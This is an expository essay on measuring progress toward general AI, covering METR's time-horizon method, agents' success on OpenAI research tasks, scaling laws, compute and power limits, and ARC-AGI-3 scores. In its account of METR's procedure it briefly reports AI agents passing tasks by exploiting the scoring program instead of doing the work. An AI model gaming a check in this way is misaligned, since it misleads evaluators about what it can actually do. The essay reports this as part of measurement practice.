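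There was a good argument that a good translator would need to know and reason about nearly everything. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen, and no dictionary contains that fact. Other sentences might depend on any other fact about the world.

The neural networks that learned to classify photographs in 2012 could do nothing else. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to networks that only translated, and the quality rose sharply. These networks learned enough regularities from millions of examples to translate most sentences correctly, without the general reasoning that people had thought necessary.

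Language models are a harder case, because the systems that handle language best today are also quite general. This gives Montalvo's idea some support, since learning to predict text brought many other abilities, though not all. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing, but zero for both memory storage and visual reasoning, which includes tasks such as rotating a shape in one's head. The analogy with NP-completeness was also loose from the start. Computer scientists have proved that NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, but nobody has proved that a method for vision would yield one for translation. Many AI problems aren't even stated precisely enough for anyone to attempt such a proof.

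This history is a reason to distrust any argument that a system must be general because it can do one hard task. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest example. Forrester notes that leading models went from scoring about 1% to nearly solving it within six months, but that GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns in a game once the run ends.

### Many services instead of one agent

Specialised systems can translate and recognise faces, and perhaps they could do everything else too. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to build many AI services, each with a bounded job such as designing a circuit or reviewing a contract. When people wanted a new service, they would use existing ones to develop it, with some gathering data and others proposing and testing designs. The collection would be general because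 it could be extended to any task, but no single service would be a general agent with its own goals.

In Drexler's picture, AI services gradually take on more work until they cover nearly all of it, with no moment when AGI arrives. If they included enough robots, these services would meet the survey definition of HLMI, but they would never pass the expert panel's test, which requires a single system.

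Drexler's case for bounded services rests partly on what customers want. A firm that needs contracts reviewed doesn't need a system that also makes long-term plans, and a bounded service is easier to test. The main objection is that much valuable work doesn't divide neatly into separate tasks. A manager's decision about one client depends on things she learned while doing five other jobs, and a chain of separate services may lose that knowledge at every handover. Drexler can reply that a service can also do the coordinating, but that service would have to know a great deal about everything, so it starts to resemble the general agent he hoped to avoid.

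In 2019, Eric Drexler argued that general AI capabilities could come from many specialised services rather than a single system. Companies have since built AI differently from how he expected, though they use it partly as he described. Developers found that one large model trained on a very wide range of data could replace many specialised ones. But customers mostly run that model as many separate copies, each with its own instructions, tools and limited task. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents among the possible routes to superintelligence, so a collection of bounded services might not stay at the human level.

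### Stages in the building of AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is less interested in how general a system is than in what happens once a developer has it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of its milestones:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
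- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence comes after these, and means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company has an automated coder only when AI working alone would be worth more to it than its engineers working without AI. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether a company has one. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI and 200 with it, while the AI alone would produce 30 because it keeps getting stuck. AI has doubled the company's output, but if the company had to choose between them, it would still keep its engineers.

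An automated coder could be very bad at law or teaching, so it might count as a narrow system on DeepMind's grid. It comes first in this sequence because it lets a developer turn research ideas into working experiments much faster, though people may still choose which ideas to try. A developer with a TED-AI can hand over those choices too, along with management and every other kind of desk work. AI would then be building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

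Superintelligence has no agreed threshold. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every individual person. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could win by building a superintelligence first. A TED-AI would fall between AGI and superintelligence on their definitions.

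### Where a current model stands

GPT-6 Astra has a different position on each scale. Some of these placements are estimates, because nobody has carried out the full tests.

| Scale | Position of GPT-6 Astra | Main obstacle to going higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's grid | Emerging AGI, with far higher performance on many tasks | Breadth, including learning new skills |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No published profile | Several faculties lack good tests |
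| OpenAI's five levels | Agents, with some work at the level of innovators | Dependability without supervision |
| Ten-domain score | No published score; probably above 57%, and at most 90% if memory storage is still at zero | Long-term memory storage |
| AI Futures Project | Short of an automated coder, as far as outsiders can tell | Work that still needs human engineers |

The first row follows from Genewein and colleagues, who equate AGI with the Competent level and write that current models are "not yet general enough". That puts Astra in the same category as the ChatGPT of 2023, which had trouble with school mathematics. Three years of rapid progress haven't changed the rating, so the scale is too coarse to be much use to a forecaster.

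The word "competent" causes further confusion. Forrester also calls Astra a "competent" AGI, but it uses its own four-stage scale, on which "competent" is the lowest stage and allows for close supervision. On DeepMind's grid, a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

The scales differ mostly in how they treat memory and learning. A system that retains nothing from one week to the next loses ten points out of a hundred on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, and fails outright by the standard of Burnell and colleagues. OpenAI's levels do not mention memory at all. The AI Futures Project counts a lack of memory only to the extent that it makes the system a worse programmer or researcher.

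Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and only the surrounding software is missing. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 gives this view some support, since it depended so heavily on the set-up. Writing about an earlier generation of models in *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answers that some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the necessary software, nobody has AGI yet. Burnell and colleagues likewise favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this has odd results, since a memory test means little if the system can look up the answers online.

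### Do the stages predict anything?

DeepMind's grid is mostly descriptive, but Morris and colleagues also predicted that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 an AI system had autonomously found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, though no general system had yet reached even the Competent level. Morris and colleagues had allowed for this, because they expected uneven systems to be given more autonomy in their strongest areas. But if such exceptions are common, a system's overall level is a poor guide to what people will trust it to do.

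The ten-domain profile gives a more specific prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers make up for missing memory by feeding a model very long inputs, and that this will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The two-week conversion of a 500,000-line program is some evidence against that view. Software may be a special case, though, because the code and its tests record nearly everything done so far. If so, AI should advance much more slowly in jobs where the important knowledge is in people's heads, such as social work or managing a team. Time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete alone, could test this if they covered such jobs as well as programming.

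The AI Futures Project makes the boldest prediction, that the first stage in its sequence helps bring about the next. If a company gets an automated coder and its research doesn't speed up, the forecast will have failed, even if all three milestones eventually arrive in the expected order. That could happen if programming isn't what holds research back. A company whose experiments are already waiting for computer chips would gain little from being able to code more experiments.

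## How much work can today's systems do on their own?

Labels such as "Emerging AGI" don't specify how large a job an AI agent can finish without help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to measure this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours at a 50% success rate on METR's tasks. On research work inside OpenAI and Google, however, agents managed only tasks of about 15 minutes or less when they had to succeed 80% of the time. Both results are probably about right, because they cover different tasks and use different success rates.

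### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a task in which the agent must write code that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

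METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. A fourth person who gave up doesn't count.
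2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 3 can be written as

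p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of four lengths:

| Task length | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Curve with *h* = 4 hours, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 28 | 93% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 15 | 50% | 50% |
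| 16 hours | 6 | 20% | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Real curves are often flatter, which pushes the two horizons further apart. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

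A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. When agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

### The results so far

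In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January, METR (2026) revised the measure, expanding the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that are eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives horizons on the revised set.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Error range |
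| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
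| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

The revision changed some models' horizons a lot, even though the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 (error range 107 to 161), and counting only from 2024 it was 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It still prefers the new set, but the change shows that the choice of tasks affects the measured speed of progress as well as its measured level.

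METR can place a model's 50% point accurately only if it has enough tasks that the model usually fails, and by spring it was running out of them. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the very wide range of the estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR called "extremely noisy". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement over Mythos Preview's 16-hour estimate, which came with a similar caution.

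*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on November 20. METR added harder tasks, and on those with checkable answers public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The increase from 16 hours to 27 isn't a clean measure of progress since the spring because the tasks had changed.

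METR also gave models work that calls for judgement, and they did much worse. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

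METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This improvement is hard to convert into a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The most common complaint about the time horizon is that its tasks are too neat. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score the result of METR's tasks, which leaves little room for sensible value judgements. The agent has nobody to coordinate or compete with. It seldom has to make careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely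 has severe consequences.

METR accepts most of this. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR (2026) also cites its finding that many code changes that pass a benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the real project.

METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different starting levels. If so, tidy tasks could show roughly how fast horizons are growing even when they misstate how long those horizons are. But the recent acceleration may be less general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. So a doubling time of 3.6 months for code doesn't establish the same speed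 for management or social work.

METR's time horizon can also understate what agents can do on very well-specified work. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by February 2026 agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but much better than a horizon of about 12 hours would suggest. These jobs were exceptionally well specified, even compared with METR's tasks. METR's figure describes one kind of work, and a model seems to have a different horizon for each kind.

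### How good is 50%?

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that the main problem with current AI is reliability. He argues that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of the headline figure.

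METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't tell us how long a task a careful employer would trust an agent to do.

An agent that succeeds half the time is still useful if its results are easy to check. When a program can test the result in a minute, the user can run the agent again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks had an independent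 50% chance, three attempts would raise overall success only from 50% to about 63%. When results are hard to check, a success is worth less because the user can't tell it from a failure.

### What the human times can and can't support

The horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the others. Witkin also calls the group of people timed small and biased, because METR's researchers recruited heavily from their own professional circles.

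ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less secure:

- Allowing for uncertain human times widened their error ranges by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that defeats some people is harder than the successful times suggest.
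- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that changes all task times by the same proportion doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler still worries that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, recent models' horizons are too low, and the true doubling time is even shorter than estimated. METR hasn't released the data needed to check this.

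Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object more fundamentally that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty. A week-long job may consist of hundreds of easy parts or depend on one hard idea, and a fast, tireless machine will handle the first kind much more easily. METR's rule against splittable tasks removes only the extreme cases. Models do fail more often as tasks get longer, so human time has some predictive value, but it leaves a lot unexplained. GPT-5, for example, consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length.

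### Does a doubling mean twice as capable?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't show that AI has become ten times as capable, because no measure of AI capability has an interval scale. On an interval scale, equal steps always represent equal amounts of the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale because one degree is the same increase in temperature on a cold day as on a hot one. But nobody has shown that doubling the horizon from one hour to two is the same improvement as doubling it from 16 hours to 32.

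Hours look like an exception because they are a perfectly good unit of time. But they measure the task, and the relation between task length and ability can be very uneven. Imagine an agent that has a fixed chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake:

- With a 93.3% chance per hour, it has a 50% chance of getting through 10 hours.
- With a 99.3% chance per hour, it has a 50% chance of getting through 100 hours.

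A gain of six percentage points in hourly reliability has multiplied the horizon by ten, so someone could describe the same improvement as small or huge, depending on which measure they use.

Lewis's argument is a reason not to infer the speed of progress from the shape of a graph, even when the graph seems to show progress slowing down. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends the line to predict when general AI will arrive. The argument is a weaker objection to comparing models, because a model with a much longer horizon is probably better at this kind of work. It also doesn't matter to an employer who only wants to know whether an agent can do a two-day programming job.

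### Agents at work

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete its own researchers' assignments without human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the results for two lengths of assignment:

| Time a person would need | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
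| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time when writing software for running models and serving them to users. Between August and October they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from METR's results, since METR's tasks are mostly software. A likely reason is that OpenAI's engineers work on a large existing system with its own conventions and hidden dependencies, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

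Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the longest tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

He then compared these figures with what METR's trend would predict, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five extra points on the index. This predicted horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long, and roughly six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long.

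Other tests of professional work have had mixed results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index.

OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of experienced professionals in a range of occupations. On a newer internal version, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is good evidence of improvement within a few months, but it doesn't show how often a client could use the work as it stands. In the same release, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and data analysis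 with real spreadsheets and reports. This score is more informative because it measures consistency, which an analyst's employer would care about.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. The models discussed here are much more capable than the ones tested then, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline.

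METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested this metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

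Six models then had up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast entry. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best model was a better deal than a person only on fairly small budgets. METR published these results in July, and newer models may do better. Still, anyone who has used an agent would recognize the pattern of making the easy gains quickly and then having trouble finding more.

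### Why both pictures can be accurate

Much of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes testers who, like new contractors, know little or nothing about the project. Suppose such a person needs five hours to fix a fault in a company's software, including four and a half hours working out how the program is organised. The engineer who wrote the program could fix it in half an hour. If an agent repaired the fault, METR would record a success on a five-hour task, even though the company would count it as half an hour's work.

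Naam cites estimates that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce the discrepancy at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three. Messier tasks and stricter standards could plausibly account for the rest, as could errors in predicting horizons from an index.

The choice of success rate matters just as much. METR's curve can be applied to OpenAI's figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands. In March the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter assignments and 0.15 for the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds, which makes β equal to 1. In October β was about 0.66. The curves then give these horizons:

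| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These numbers are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which lie well outside the range of the two bands. But they suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long assignments but not much more dependable on short ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast, though slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which fits Naam's finding that it grew far more slowly than the forecasts had implied.

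Failures unrelated to task length would produce this pattern. Suppose 15% of assignments fail because the request is unclear, a tool breaks or the agent lacks a fact that everyone in the office knows. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. For the model in the earlier worked example, this would cut the 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes. Further training on long, tidy tasks would do little to prevent those failures. METR's tasks cause few of them because METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

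Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening every month. The evidence at 80% reliability supports him, but part of the widening may come from how people use the agents. Researchers who find that an agent can handle routine four-hour jobs will start giving it difficult four-hour jobs, and its success rate will then rise more slowly than its ability. OpenAI could check this by giving each new model the same set of old assignments. Until someone does, the workplace figures are a better guide to what agents can do today than to how fast they are improving.

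## Can current methods and resources go the rest of the way?

By late 2026 AI agents could finish some programming jobs that take a person more than a day, but they still failed at many short ones. Developers hope to close the remaining gap mostly by continuing to add chips, do more training and build larger models. Companies may not be able to keep increasing these inputs, and even if they can, AI may not gain the missing abilities.

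### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and compared their errors. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the results fitted this formula:

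L(*C*) = (*C*_c / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the training compute and *C*_c is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the error is 2, a typical *p* is 13.5%. Cutting the error by 11%, to 1.78, raises that to about 17%.

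The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that the error eventually approaches zero, and nobody can always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of it in their data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds a floor, L∞, so that extra compute shrinks only the part of the error above it:

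L(*C*) = L∞ + *A* · *C*^−α

It also notes that the exponent differs between experimental settings, so the law summarizes measurements made in particular settings and is not a theorem. Still, the regularity is strong. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies get an exponent near 0.05 when they leave out the floor. It also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

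Predicting a model's abilities is much harder than predicting its error. The compute behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which by Kaplan's formula would cut the error by 37%. Over the same years, partly because of better methods, models went from writing plausible paragraphs to proving famous theorems. Nobody could have predicted that progress from the formula, and nobody can use it to predict what another 10,000-fold increase would bring.

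### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, gives these growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5x since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5x |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x since 2023 |

Multiplying growth in cost by growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49, or 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. So the growth comes mostly from spending more money and less from better chips.

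Training compute is also growing twice as fast as chip sales. If training runs don't get longer, the largest ones will take a share of the world's new chips that doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that most AI chips are used by organisations other than the leading developers, so this share still has room to grow. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Its computing capacity grows faster than its power use because newer chips do more work per watt.

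### Which limit comes first

Text was expected to run out before other resources. DeepMind estimated in 2022 that developers get the most from a given budget by increasing training data with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute calls for 2.2 times as much text each year. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but progress hasn't slowed. Developers have shifted effort toward reinforcement learning, which needs less new text but many tasks that can be scored reliably.

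The next limit is probably the size and power supply of data centres. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it would perform:

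1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.7 × 10^27 operations

That is about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4, and almost exactly what the largest run would use in November 2026 if compute grew fivefold a year. But Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, only 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would by then use 6.5 times as much compute as in November 2026. To keep up that growth, developers would have to train for longer, use lower-precision arithmetic or spread a run over several sites.

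Spreading training runs across data centres helps until a company runs short of electricity altogether. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues expected power to limit training runs before chips or data did, capping a run in 2030 at roughly 2 × 10^29 operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in spring 2029. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build. Epoch AI nevertheless expects present trends to continue through 2030.

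Money could run short at about the same time. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. If that spending kept tripling each year, OpenAI alone would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than 1% of the world's economic output. Revenue would have to grow nearly as fast. It was doing so in the spring, when Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue had grown 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. He doubted that this growth could last, partly because there weren't enough chips to serve the customers. The price of renting a chip had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

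None of these limits would stop progress altogether. Even if spending stayed flat, better chips would give a developer about 1.5 times as much compute each year. By Kaplan's formula, the error would then fall by 2% a year instead of 8%.

Falling prices are another reason to think a shortage of chips may not stop progress. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Chips improve by only about 1.5 times a year, so even at the low end, a factor of six has come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, better training and more efficient software. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. But falling prices don't guarantee new abilities, because it is easier to make a known ability cheaper than to produce a new one.

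### What the critics say is missing

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics. Several well-known critics have given specific reasons for their doubts.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build an alternative to language models. He has raised $1.03 billion for it. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he objects that language models have no lasting memory, don't learn from new experience, and have no grounding in the physical world. He wants AI to learn a "world model", an internal model that lets it predict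 the results of its actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling language models a dead end in July.

Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. He now worries about judgement on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), he predicted that the model would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

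François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, is most concerned with learning from few examples. He has argued that the field's focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skills and the ability to handle a new problem, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in spring 2026, he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports.

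### Learning an unfamiliar game

The rapid improvement came within six months. Chollet (2026) had reported that people could solve every one of the new games while the leading models scored below 1%. These are the scores that followed on ARC Prize's standard set-up:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
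| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier models often worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both older versions of the benchmark but still below 8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. He joked about extending the chart's line to the end of the year, and even that projection turned out to be too cautious.

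Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from OpenAI's own harness, the program that passes information between a model and the outside world. The harness accounts for the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, so Constantin (2026) is partly right to credit it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the harness only helps Astra remember its own reasoning and adds no knowledge of the games. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6.

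Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions they needed on each level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but acknowledges that it no longer does on this test.

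So Astra overcame the barrier Chollet had described most precisely, at least in small closed worlds. ARC Prize, whose analysis Chollet helped review, calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't consider Astra an AGI. Its definition requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Efficiency can be measured in money as well as actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the whole benchmark has 135 games, so Astra cost at least $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, in which case its low action count leaves out a great deal of practice.

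While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own shorthand, recording objects, rules and plans almost as a program would. Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. The notes support his view that symbols are useful for this kind of problem. But Astra invented the notation itself, which counts against the stronger view that engineers must build the symbolic part by hand.

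### What the mathematical proofs show

In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long chains of reasoning. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand and the answer is 10,000 words long, that probability is about 1 in 22,000.

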